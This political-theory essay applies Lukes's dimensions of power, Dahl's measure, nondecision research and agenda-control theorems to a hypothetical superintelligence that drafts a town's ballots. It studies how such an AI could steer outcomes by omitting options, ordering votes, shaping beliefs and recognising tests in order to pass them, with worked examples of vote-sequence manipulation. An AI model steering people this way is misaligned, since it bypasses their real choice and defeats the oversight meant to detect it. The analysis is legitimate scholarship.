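# Lukes's three dimensions of power and a superintelligence that never overrules anyone

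## What are the three dimensions of power, and what kind of superintelligence is in question?

In social and political theory, power usually means the capacity of one person or group to secure the compliance of another. Theorists distinguish this power over others from the power to get things done, which a person alone on an island may have. Since the 1970s, many theorists have followed the sociologist Steven Lukes in dividing power over others into three dimensions: prevailing in open conflict, controlling which matters come up for decision, and shaping what people believe and want so that no conflict arises. The scheme grew out of a dispute about who ran American cities in the 1950s. It also bears on whether a machine far more capable than any human could have power over people even if it never blocked or reversed their decisions.

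### How the debate arose

The quarrel began with two books. In 1953 Floyd Hunter published a study of Atlanta. He asked well-placed residents who the most powerful people in the city were, and concluded that a fairly small number of corporate leaders ran it. Three years later C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole United States, arguing that the business, political and military leaders at the top of its largest organisations formed a single "power elite". According to Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, political scientists scorned both books, especially Hunter's method of asking people for their opinions.

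Robert Dahl of Yale responded by counting who won actual decisions. In New Haven he looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, found that different people got their way in each, and concluded that no single elite governed the city, a view that became known as "pluralist". According to Domhoff, later studies of Atlanta that used both Hunter's and Dahl's methods supported Hunter's findings. Domhoff also disputes Dahl's account of New Haven. But the lasting disagreement was about what researchers should look for to find power.

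In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) took a position that Stone (2006) describes as neither elitist nor pluralist. They accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter's side but thought the pluralists saw only one of power's two faces. In their view, some people also exercise power by working to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public life, and the most successful of them never have to take part in a decision on those issues. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues.

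Lukes (2005), in *Power*, an enlarged edition of a short 1974 book, argues that Bachrach and Baratz did not go far enough because they still looked for conflict. In their later work, researchers could speak of power only if somebody held a grievance, even one that never got a hearing. Where researchers found no grievance, they were to presume that people agreed. Lukes objected that the powerful may have produced that agreement.

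### The three dimensions

In the first dimension, the person with power is the one who prevails when preferences openly conflict. For example, a father wants to keep the family shop and his grown daughter wants to sell it. They argue, and the shop stays open. An observer can tell which of them has power by counting who wins their arguments.

In the second dimension, power is control over which matters come up for decision. Suppose the same father chooses what the family talks about at Sunday lunch, and everybody knows that selling the shop is not to be discussed. The daughter has a grievance and may confide it to a friend, but it never comes up for the family to decide.

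The third dimension of power shapes what people believe and want. In this case, the daughter has heard since childhood that decent people do not sell what their grandparents built. She wants to keep the shop, so she has no disagreement or grievance to raise. An observer who calls this power needs some reason to think she would have wanted something else with a different upbringing, because she may simply like the shop.

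In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin argues that the label "one-dimensional" fits one of the measures Dahl used in New Haven, but not his concept of power. Dahl had defined power in 1957 as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do, which covers agendas and upbringing as well as open fights. He also once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence, which suggests that his concept had more than one dimension. Daniel Little objects in *Lukes on power* that the word "dimensions" suggests quantities that vary independently, whereas Lukes's three seem more like tools in a toolkit.

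Lukes now treats the three dimensions as inseparable in practice. In a recent preface to the book, which Circus Bazaar published, he gives the example that censorship can lead people to censor themselves, and people who keep within a boundary long enough may come to believe in it. So the dimensions are best taken as three places to look for power, and one relationship may involve all three.

Lukes also corrected his own definition. In 1974 he defined having power over someone as affecting them in a way that went against their interests. By 2005 he thought this was mistaken, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because a powerful person may advance other people's interests instead of harming them. Both corrections matter for a well-meaning machine that refrains from using its power.

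### The case

Superintelligence here means an AI far better than any human at predicting, planning and persuading. It is an agent with aims, which need not be bad. It never overrules people, meaning that it never blocks, reverses or punishes a choice they have made. It carries out whatever a person or group chooses.

The superintelligence never overrules anyone, but it writes the menu and sets the conditions. The menu is the set of options people have for a given choice. The conditions are the standing circumstances in which people choose and grow up: prices, rules, schooling, information, and what happens if nobody chooses anything.

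Some writers on AI have described something close to this as an ideal. In the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, imagined a good one that would set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that many people would not be grateful to find themselves under the control of such a system, however loving its design. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. The superintelligence considered here remains more active than Yudkowsky's, since it keeps writing new menus and adjusting the conditions.

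Suppose a town owns a stretch of empty land along its river, and the residents vote on what to do with it. The superintelligence drafts the plans on the ballot, say a park, a housing estate and a boatyard. It builds whichever plan wins, exactly as described. It also sets rents and bus fares, runs the schools, and operates the news and search services from which the residents learn about flood risks, building costs and one another's opinions. It has never set aside a result, and nobody has ever suffered for how they voted.

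A researcher who counted victories in this town, as Dahl did in New Haven, would find some residents prevailing over others and the superintelligence prevailing over no one. A researcher following Bachrach and Baratz would ask about the woman who wants the land left as a flood meadow but finds no such plan on the ballot, while Lukes would ask how the residents came to like parks.

### Why somebody has to write the menu

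Telling the superintelligence to leave people's choices alone doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first arrange the options people choose from.

The standard illustration is the cafeteria in Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), whose director discovers that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She can arrange the food to make them better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, but the dishes have to be in some order. Defaults work the same way. Most American employers with a retirement savings plan used to enrol only the employees who filled in a form. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which automatic enrolment, with a right to opt out, raised initial participation from 49 to 86 percent. An employer can instead require everyone to make an explicit choice, but this also affects enrolment, producing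 more than the form does and less than the automatic rule.

Sunstein (2024) lists ballots among the things that have a design whether anyone wishes it or not. The riverside plans must come in some order and some number, with descriptions of some length, and something must happen to the land if hardly anyone votes. The point also applies to which options exist. In *Expanding the Nudge*, Grill (2014) gives the example of subway passengers who form a taste for the sweets in a station's vending machines, though nobody need feel thwarted if the station never had any. The same is true of conditions in the town. Rents have to be at some level and schools have to teach something, and either may affect what people come to want from a riverbank.

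Ivanković and Moles (2025) argue in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* that less about choice architecture is unavoidable than its enthusiasts have claimed. Surroundings will always influence people somehow, which critics of steering never denied. But nobody has to steer people towards their own good, because a cafeteria manager can simply aim at profit.

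Ivanković and Moles distinguish control over an arrangement, which anyone in charge of a cafeteria has, from control over its effects on behaviour, which requires predicting them. In their example, a manager named Carolyn can predict fairly well what her customers will eat under any available layout, including the current one. Even if she changes nothing, she has chosen the effects of leaving the layout as it is. Her colleague Naïve Bill knows only one trick, learned in a week of training, and he can decline to use it.

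The superintelligence is in Carolyn's position to a far greater degree. Carolyn can predict how customers' choices will shift overall, but not what any one customer will choose. An AI much better than humans at prediction might know how particular residents would vote under each possible ballot. It could not then claim to have left the outcome to chance just by leaving the ballot unchanged.

Ivanković and Moles consider two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to randomise, which works well enough for the order of three plans on a ballot. But they doubt that anyone can say what randomising the layout of a park would mean, and somebody would still have to draw up the pool of plans for the lottery. The second is to keep the expert away from the job. They grant that this would work in principle but think it is often impractical or undesirable.

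That concession matters a good deal for the town, because the residents need some ballot but the superintelligence doesn't have to write it. A committee of neighbours could do so, though their ballot would probably be worse.

It also doesn't settle whether writing them is power. Lukes observes that every theory of power starts from the idea that one party affects another. Because people affect each other in countless ways all the time, he argues, a theory also needs an account of what makes some effects significant. Bachrach and Baratz give an example in a footnote. A farmer who sells a thousandth of one percent of the wheat supply affects the calculations of other buyers and sellers, just as General Motors affects how car prices are set, but it would be strange to call the farmer powerful. Whoever wrote the riverside ballot could be more like the farmer or more like General Motors.

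Some critics of nudging distinguish deliberate design from surroundings that nobody arranged for effect, which may influence people without anybody having power over them. If Ivanković and Moles are right, this distinction matters much less morally once someone can foresee the effects of every arrangement, including the untouched one. Their conclusion is about what a designer may permissibly do, not whether Carolyn has power. They say that nobody can blame her for arranging the food, since she had to, but that she must still answer for how she arranged it. In his recent preface, Lukes counts nudging among the ways some people have power over others, and leaves open whether it may be beneficent.

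Several questions about the town remain. If no resident has ever lost to the superintelligence, does it have any power over them? When everyone votes freely, how much of the result can it fix in advance by choosing the plans and their order? Can it have power through the residents' own wants, and would a system that only tried to satisfy those wants end up changing them? Would our judgment of its power change if everything it did were good for the town, or if it could overrule a vote but never would? Lukes attributes power to human agents and not to machines, so should we attribute it to the superintelligence at all? And what rules would the residents have to write to get its help without being subject to its power?

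## If it never overrules anyone, has it no power?

Lukes explains that for each decision he studied in New Haven, Dahl recorded who had initiated the proposal that finally won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and who had made a proposal that failed. Dahl counted these as successes and defeats, and rated the people with the largest share of the successes as most influential. The political scientist Nelson Polsby, who defended the approach, argued that open conflict comes closest to an experimental test of people's capacity to affect outcomes.

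This kind of count gives the superintelligence no victories in the riverside town. If the park wins, that doesn't count as a win for the superintelligence, because it drafted all three plans and campaigned for none of them. A stricter test that Dahl proposed in 1958 gives the same result. He wrote that to show that a ruling elite exists, a researcher needs a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite's preferences run against those of other groups, and must find that the elite regularly wins. The superintelligence has never announced a preference against anyone's, so there are no such decisions to sample.

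However, Dahl's book also suggests a rough test of influence, which is to count how often a person initiates a policy over opposition, vetoes other people's policies, or initiates a policy that nobody opposes. Drafting every ballot might well count as the third of these. Lukes thinks that including the third contradicts the rest of Dahl's method, which relies on conflict to detect power.

Lukes also explains why conflict is useful to a researcher. Any claim that A exercised power over B implies a claim about what B would have done otherwise, which he calls the relevant counterfactual. When A and B openly want different things and A wins, the researcher can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Without a conflict, the researcher has to find this out some other way. So the superintelligence's record of never overruling anyone is weak evidence that it lacks power, because the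 situation that would have tested its power never came up.

### Dahl's definition and its measure

*The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) begins with a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most normally go straight ahead.

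Dahl turned this idea into a number. Take the probability that B does something if A performs a certain act, and call it p₁. Then take the probability that B does the same thing if A does not perform the act, and call it p₂. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance when he doesn't, M is the difference, 0.3. In another of Dahl's examples, a student named Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 0.99 chance if Dahl threatens to fail him, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. M is zero when the act makes no difference and negative when it backfires, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the boy goes swimming.

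The formula has no term for conflict, victory or refusal. Suppose that 60 percent of the residents would vote for the flood meadow if it were on the ballot. The superintelligence's act is leaving the meadow off, and the response is that a resident does not vote for it. With the meadow off the ballot, the probability of that response is 1, since nobody can vote for it. With the meadow on the ballot, the probability for a random resident is 0.4. So M = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, even though the superintelligence has not refused anybody anything.

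That figure is for a single resident. The effect on the town's decision is larger. A plan with 60 percent support wins if it is on the ballot and cannot win if it isn't, so M for the decision is 1, the highest possible value. If only 5 percent of residents want the meadow, M is 0.05 for a random resident and probably close to zero for the decision.

These numbers describe one act and one kind of response, and Dahl did not think such numbers could be added into a total. He compared his power to get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon with the power of the New Haven police to keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable. So 0.6 is not the superintelligence's total power over the town. A fuller account would have to cover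 every ballot it drafts and every price and rule it sets, with the number of people each affects.

M also ignores intention, so a human clerk who forgot to list the meadow would score 0.6 too. Baldwin argues that Dahl's definition is narrower than M, because in ordinary English "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. On that reading, the clerk may not have exercised power. The superintelligence is harder to exempt because it can predict the vote under either ballot, although foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it.

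Dahl's measure gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If state law would have kept the meadow off the ballot anyway, a resident cannot vote for it whatever the superintelligence does, and M is zero. Lukes would say that the state and the superintelligence both exercise power here, in what he calls the "operative" sense, though neither makes a difference given the other. A superintelligence could therefore score low on Dahl's measure only because another institution would have left out the same plans.

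So Dahl's method and his definition can give different answers, and Dahl had expected something of the kind. He wrote in 1957 that any formal definition true to the ordinary idea of power would be hard to apply, and that researchers would have to use substitutes suited to their data. According to Baldwin, the tally of initiatives and vetoes was one of six such substitutes in the New Haven book, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked it without citing the 1957 article. Lukes has since accepted that the 1957 definition is wide enough to cover all three dimensions, but he thinks it is too wide to be the idea that guided the research. Who is right about that hardly matters for the riverside town. The superintelligence has won no victories, but it can still have a lot of power by Dahl's definition.

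### Following people or leading them

Dahl ran into a harder problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. They wanted to compare what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill with what it did when he worked against it. There was no systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so the researchers used each senator's own vote as a stand-in.

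Dahl saw how this ranking could go wrong. A senator could take no position, guess which way the majority will go, and vote with it. If he always guessed correctly, he would rank highest, even though the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. Dahl called such a senator a "chameleon". He also described a "satellite", who always copies one powerful colleague and so ranks as high as that colleague.

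Bachrach and Baratz describe the same trap in judging the power of people who make proposals. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, they will all become law, but that doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Bachrach and Baratz call this the "rule of anticipated reactions", the political theorist Carl Friedrich's term for how people adjust what they propose or demand to the response they expect.

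A superintelligence could be very good at fitting its proposals to what people will accept. Suppose it drafts a town's budget, which the residents accept or reject each year, and they have accepted it ten times running. The voting record would look the same whether it had worked out what the residents wanted and proposed that, or had worked out what they would put up with and picked whatever suited its own aims within those limits.

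Dahl's solution for the senators was to look at what they did before the vote. He also held that A has power over B only if A acts before B responds. In his example, a company president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had suggested every one of them. In the town, a researcher could ask residents what they want before they see the draft. If they ask for cheaper buses in March and the May draft includes cheaper buses, the superintelligence is probably following them, unless its own news service gave them the idea in February.

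Timing won't settle everything, because the residents might be willing to pass many different budgets. If they would accept any of twenty, their wishes limit the superintelligence to those twenty, but its own aims may determine which one they get. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to change one while holding the other fixed. The residents have some power over the superintelligence if its draft changes when their wishes change. The superintelligence can at the same time have power over them, if they would have passed a different budget had its aims been different.

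The second comparison is close to a definition that Dahl adopted later. Baldwin reports that in 1976 Dahl, following his student Jack Nagel, began to define influence in terms of A's preferences leading to a change in B's behaviour, because this made anticipated reactions easier to handle. Nobody can rerun a presidency with a different president's preferences, but researchers might, at least in principle, be able to give copies of a superintelligence with different aims the same survey of residents and compare the budgets they draft. If all the copies wrote the same budget, that would be good evidence that the residents' wishes had determined it. But a superintelligence might recognise the test and behave accordingly, so the result would be only as good as the researchers' ability to disguise the test.

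Anticipation was central to the pluralists' account of New Haven. Dahl argued that voters there had indirect influence because politicians thought about the next election. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, adds that he had observed Mayor Richard Lee directly and found him constantly concerned with the next election. Lukes replies that anticipation can also protect an elite, because politicians may avoid raising anything they know a powerful group would dislike.

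### How matters stay off the ballot

People with little power anticipate reactions too. Bachrach and Baratz take an example from a study of Springdale, the researchers' name for a small American town. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally decided everything unanimously, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had decided against the administrators, so a researcher who tallied the town's decisions would find no trace of their grievances.

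Bachrach and Baratz explained silences like this by the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. He wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". The bias consists of the prevailing values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that regularly benefit some people at the expense of others. Bachrach and Baratz thought that it usually favours a minority, though it often favours a majority.

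The meaning of their word "nondecision" changed somewhat. In 1963 a nondecision could happen without anyone deciding anything, because values and rules alone could keep a grievance from coming up. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, which Lukes quotes at length, a nondecision is a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the values or interests of the person deciding. This can happen at several stages. People may never voice the demand, or may voice it only among themselves. It may be blocked before it reaches the body that decides, or that body may approve it and officials may then ruin it when they carry it out.

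A promise never to overrule anyone covers only what happens after the vote. The superintelligence builds the winning plan exactly as described. But the woman who wants the flood meadow may have asked for it and then not found it on the ballot. Or she may have mentioned it only to her sister. Nobody would have punished her for asking, but she had noticed over the years that plans like hers never appear, and she thought there was no point.

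Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished five ways in which A can get B to comply. The right-hand column applies them to the town.

| Form | How it works | In the riverside town |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | B gives in because A threatens a serious loss | Absent, because nobody suffers for how they vote |
| Influence | B changes course without any threat, for example out of respect for A | Residents vote for the park because they think the superintelligence likes it |
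| Authority | B finds the demand reasonable, or accepts the procedure behind it | Residents accept the ballot because they trust the way the superintelligence drafts it |
| Force | A takes away B's choice between complying and not complying | The meadow is not on the ballot, so nobody can vote for it |
| Manipulation | B complies without recognising where the demand comes from or what exactly it is | Residents have no idea that the superintelligence left a plan out |

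In the 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz kept the word "power" for what the table calls coercion. They distinguished it from authority and force with the example of an armed sentry who orders strangers to halt. One stranger is a trained soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, so the gun is irrelevant and the sentry has authority over him. Another charges the gate and the sentry shoots him. The sentry has used force, but he has also failed, because the man did not comply. A third ignores the order because he wants the sentry to kill him. They say this man had power over the sentry, because he used the sentry's duty to get what he wanted.

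In Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 usage, power requires a threat, so a superintelligence that never punishes anyone has none. Lukes points out that they also used the word more broadly, for every kind of successful control, and this broader use suits the town better. The missing meadow fits their definition of force fairly well, though the label is slightly awkward because they were thinking of physical violence. Removing the threat changes what Bachrach and Baratz would call the relationship, but the residents still can't vote for the meadow.

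Bachrach and Baratz speak of a nondecision only where people have a grievance, either overt or covert. An overt grievance has already become an issue in the political system, while a covert one remains outside the system but is still observable to an investigator. If there is no sign of either, they add, a political analyst cannot tell whether people's agreement is genuine, and perhaps only a philosopher could usefully take up the problem.

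### US Steel and the air in Gary

The best-known attempt to study such a silence is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, he first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of their populations could fully explain the differences between cities. He then examined two neighbouring Indiana cities, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962.

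East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, while Gary had a strong one and was dominated by a single company, US Steel, which had built the city and kept it prosperous. Crenson argues that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep people in Gary from raising the issue of air pollution for a long time. When activists did raise it, the executives agreed that pollution was terrible and did nothing one way or the other. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" one activist recalled. The issue eventually came up anyway, largely because of the threat of state or federal action. Even then, according to Crenson, US Steel influenced the content of the pollution law without taking any action.

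Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or where it kept silent about pollution. A strong party organisation usually made it less likely too. Crenson's explanation was that clean air benefits everybody a little and costs a few companies a lot, so it offers party leaders few of the specific favours they trade in. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, apparently because the party could use it to bargain for industry's support.

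He also found that issues affect one another. In cities concerned about attracting business, people tended to ignore dirty air. A superintelligence that wanted a town to talk less about its air might not need to keep the subject off the ballot if an attractive proposal for new jobs would crowd it out.

Gary and East Chicago differed in both their companies and parties, so these two cities alone cannot show which difference mattered. The larger comparison of 51 cities helps, but Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complains that Crenson reduced them to "little more than statistical artifacts" and lost sight of them as communities. Debnam accepts that it is legitimate to ask why a community did not do something, and thinks the answer concerns power if someone can show the inaction was intentional.

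Baldwin's more serious objection is to the lesson that Lukes draws. Lukes says that people would surely rather not be poisoned, assuming that they would not lose their jobs if pollution were controlled. Baldwin replies that this assumption is the central issue. A steelworker in Gary might have weighed his health against his wages and decided to keep quiet. East Chicago is only a partial answer to this objection. Its workers also depended on steel, but the city had several employers, so they may have had less to fear from any one of them.

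US Steel may simply have been lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the view that people who get what they want without trying have luck, not power. If Gary's residents had been indifferent to smoke, the company would have been lucky to operate there. But if they kept quiet because of what they thought the company might do, its position caused their silence, and "luck" seems the wrong word. The word fits the superintelligence even less well, because it writes every ballot in the riverside town and knows what will follow from each, whereas US Steel did not write Gary's political agenda. Whether the superintelligence is also responsible for everything it leaves undone is a separate question.

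### Which of the things that never happened?

Critics of this kind of research thought it had no reliable starting point. Polsby observed, in a passage that Lukes quotes, that every event has an infinity of alternatives that did not occur. The riverside ballot omits the flood meadow, but it also omits a zoo, a cathedral and a rifle range. A researcher free to choose among the omissions can make the town look as unequal as she likes. Polsby would have let researchers count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but he objected to counting those that only the researcher thought important.

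Wolfinger argued that research on nondecisions relies on unrealistic assumptions about politics and needs data that are difficult or impossible to collect, and that even the available data would not show who has power. His best point is that if a nondecision is any decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker, as the 1970 definition has it, then the decision-maker seems to commit one every time he wins. He lists what Bachrach and Baratz had counted as nondecisions in their Baltimore research, including conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even a business association's support for racial integration, which they thought had helped to keep middle-class and militant black residents apart. It is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against a claim that all of these support.

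Lukes reports another of Wolfinger's arguments. If people don't behave as a researcher's theory says they would when left to themselves, someone may have exercised power over them, or the theory may be wrong. Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Lukes praises the political scientist Frederick Frey for an interesting defence of Bachrach and Baratz, but according to Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, Frey seemed to agree with him that their proposed research procedures were unsatisfactory.

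Debnam thought the concept conflated cases where a person secretly keeps an issue from coming up with cases where it fails to come up because of general values and procedures that nobody in particular controls. If the riverside town has always voted only on things to build, the meadow might be missing from the vote through custom, without anyone having kept it off. But this excuse is weaker when the superintelligence also writes the voting rules and runs the schools, because the custom then continues partly through its own work.

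Bachrach and Baratz had already given part of their reply in 1963. They admitted that a nondecision is invisible, but said researchers can observe the grievance and the values and rules that stand in its way, for example by talking to the school administrators in Springdale. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they answered Debnam and accused him of contradicting himself, since he held both that researchers could observe the acts in question by studying decisions and that these acts were non-events nobody could observe.

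Lukes replied that power may have been exercised even when this is difficult to show. He asks the researcher for grounds to think that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and for an account of how the powerful party prevented it. Comparison with a similar place can supply those grounds, as East Chicago did for Gary. Doing nothing can also have definite consequences, if acting would have produced a known result. For example, US Steel could have taken a public position on the smoke, which might have started the fight that the activist wanted.

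The critics seem right that the 1970 definition covers far too much. But they have not shown that research on non-events is impossible, and some of the obstacles they describe would be smaller in the riverside town than in American cities. The ballot has a known author, so nobody has to guess how the meadow stayed off it. A nearby town where a committee of neighbours writes the ballot could serve as the comparison case, as East Chicago did. Polsby's own rule deals with the cathedral and the rifle range, because a researcher can ask the residents whether they want either.

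### A ballot with everything on it

Suppose the researcher asks, and a few hundred residents say they want the meadow. Some of them told the superintelligence and some never bothered. The superintelligence then has second-dimension power over them, even by Polsby's cautious standard for which omissions count, because it has kept off the ballot something that a significant number of people wanted. It has this power without ever having reversed a vote, since these residents never had a chance to vote for the meadow.

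The obvious remedy is for the superintelligence to list every plan that any resident asks for, and to interview people in confidence to find those who have stopped asking. The meadow would then go on the ballot, along with a skate park and a miniature railway. Someone still has to choose the order of the plans and the method of counting, and with a long list those choices can greatly affect the result. But a researcher who looked for suppressed grievances, overt or covert, would no longer find any about which plans were on the ballot.

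Dahl's measure could still find power where nobody has a grievance. Perhaps 60 percent of the residents would vote for a floating market if they saw the plan, but none of them has ever thought of one. Leaving it off the ballot scores 0.6, the same as leaving off the meadow. An AI much better than people at planning might know of hundreds of such plans. It could give the residents all of them, too many to read, or it could choose which to include. If it chose, Polsby would ask who had picked this plan out of the infinitely many missing ones. The answer would be the superintelligence or the researcher, because the residents would not have noticed that anything was missing.

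The residents might also want only parks because they went to schools where they learned that a good town has parks. They would then choose a park even from a ballot listing every possible plan, and nobody would object. Bachrach and Baratz's rule would require the researcher to presume that the residents agreed. By 1975 Bachrach and Baratz had become uneasy about cases like this. They suspected that their idea of an interest was still too narrow to deal with a community where nobody dissents, and that Crenson and Lukes might be right that it was a mistake to rely on what people themselves took their interests to be.

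## How far can the one who writes the menu decide the result?

Even if the superintelligence lists every plan that anyone in the riverside town asks for, it still has to choose the order in which the town votes on them. With as few as three plans, that order can decide which one wins.

### Three plans and three possible winners

Suppose the residents fall into three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

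| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Park | Housing | Boatyard |
| Renters | Housing | Boatyard | Park |
| Boat owners | Boatyard | Park | Housing |

Two groups out of three prefer the park to housing, two prefer housing to the boatyard, and two prefer the boatyard to the park. Each group has a clear ranking, but whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another.

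The town votes on two plans at a time, and the winner of the first vote meets the remaining plan. Housing beats the boatyard, the boatyard beats the park, and the park beats housing, so the winner of the first vote always loses the second. The superintelligence can therefore get whichever plan it likes by holding it back for the second vote, even though everybody votes freely and it builds whatever they choose.

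Residents who see this coming can vote differently. If the superintelligence holds back the park until the last vote, the renters can see that housing, their favorite, would lose to the park, which they like least. So they join the boat owners in voting for the boatyard, which then beats the park. This only helps if the superintelligence didn't expect it. If all the residents think ahead like this, the superintelligence can get the park by holding back housing instead, and it can still get either of the other two plans by choosing the right order.

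None of this works if one plan would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. That plan wins in any order, and the superintelligence can stop it only by keeping it off the ballot, as with the flood meadow. There is always such a plan when the choices differ in a single respect, such as how much to spend, and each resident likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite amount. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that the plan that wins is then the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people wanting less as wanting more. But most real plans differ in several respects, and then usually no plan beats all the others.

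### McKelvey's theorem

Each plan for the riverbank can be pictured as a point on a map, where one direction shows how much land to build on and the other how much to spend. Each resident has a favourite point and prefers plans closer to it. McKelvey (1976) proved, in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, that a chain of majority votes leads from any plan to any other if the map has two or more dimensions and every plan on it would lose a majority vote to some other plan. An agenda setter, who chooses the proposals or their order, can then get any result if the setter knows what the voters want and the voters are sincere. Sincere voters choose whichever of the two plans in front of them they prefer, without thinking about later votes.

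The condition that no plan is unbeatable is almost always met. With an odd number of voters, a plan is unbeatable only if it lies on every line across the map that has no more than half of the residents' favourite points on either side. This would require the residents' opinions to balance almost perfectly around that plan.

Miller explains why the theorem holds. Though the lines rarely meet at one point, they usually all pass through a fairly small area in the middle of the map. Theorists call the smallest circle that touches them all the "yolk". Unless the lines do meet, every plan loses to some other plan that is further from the centre of the yolk. The setter can therefore propose a series of plans, each a bit further out than the last, and win every vote. Eventually the current plan is so extreme that a majority would prefer any plan much closer to the middle, and the setter then proposes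 the plan it wanted all along.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. He points out that the chain can even end at a plan that is worse for every voter than some alternative.

This takes only three votes, even though a majority approves each step. Suppose three neighbourhoods share a grant of $90,000, and each cares only about its own share. Any money they don't receive goes to a project that the superintelligence favours. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

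| Proposal | Hillside | Millbank | Harbour | Project | Better off than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | Hillside, Millbank |
| Second | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | Hillside, Harbour |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | Millbank, Harbour |

Each proposal makes two neighbourhoods slightly better off than they were just before it, so it passes. By the end, the project has almost all the money.

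### Voters who look ahead

Theorists long thought that foresight would protect voters like these neighbourhoods from such results. According to Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, earlier work by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that voters who think ahead limit a setter who must announce all the proposals in advance. The setter can get only plans that the existing arrangement does not "cover", which is often a severe limit. One plan covers another if it wins a majority vote against that plan and against every plan that the other beats or ties with.

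Ali and colleagues asked what happens if the setter can instead choose each proposal after seeing the last result. With enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite, whatever plan it starts from, if the problem is "manipulable". This means that for every plan except the setter's favourite, there is another plan that both the setter and a majority prefer. The result holds even though the setter can no longer commit to a sequence of proposals.

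In the grant example, suppose the neighbourhoods know that there will be exactly three votes and can work out what the superintelligence would propose next in every case. Under the first proposal, Harbour gives up 30 and gets nothing. If the proposal fails, the superintelligence can use the two remaining votes to reach the division in which Harbour gets 1. If the proposal passes, Harbour ends up with 2, so it votes yes. Millbank also votes yes, because it will end up with 1 if the proposal passes and nothing if it fails. The same two neighbourhoods vote yes in all three rounds, knowing how the grant will finally be divided.

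Harbour and Millbank could each keep 30 if they made a binding agreement to reject everything. The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that they can't. In a small town people can make promises and hold each other to them, so the real result would probably be less extreme. But the agreement would have to hold even though the setter can offer either side slightly more to break it.

Ali and colleagues show that disputes over dividing money are manipulable, and that adding payments to any other dispute makes it manipulable too. In these cases, three rounds under simple majority rule are enough for the setter to decide the result. When plans can be represented as points in a space, the problem is almost always manipulable if the space has three or more dimensions. A setter facing a question with fewer dimensions could therefore bundle it with other questions, even settled ones.

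The setter's power also depends on having a deadline. In related models without one, voters can always reopen the question, and the setter has much less power. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter with no natural deadline would benefit from inventing one. In the riverside town, the superintelligence might not need to invent one, since it already sets the conditions for the vote.

### How far from the centre?

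McKelvey's theorem doesn't give the number of votes the setter needs. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that it can be very large. They assume that each voter prefers the plan nearer their own ideal, and they measure distance in radii of the yolk. A single vote can move the result at most two radii further from the yolk's centre. If the current plan is ten radii out and the setter wants one that is thirty out, it needs at least ten votes, and to come near that minimum the proposals must jump from one side of the map to the other.

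Rules can make this harder. If no proposal may lie more than six radii from the current plan, a setter ten radii out can gain less than a third of the usual maximum per vote. At thirty radii it can gain only a tenth. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, especially when there are many voters, so a superintelligence that wanted to turn the whole riverbank into a missile range would probably need more votes than it could get meetings to hold.

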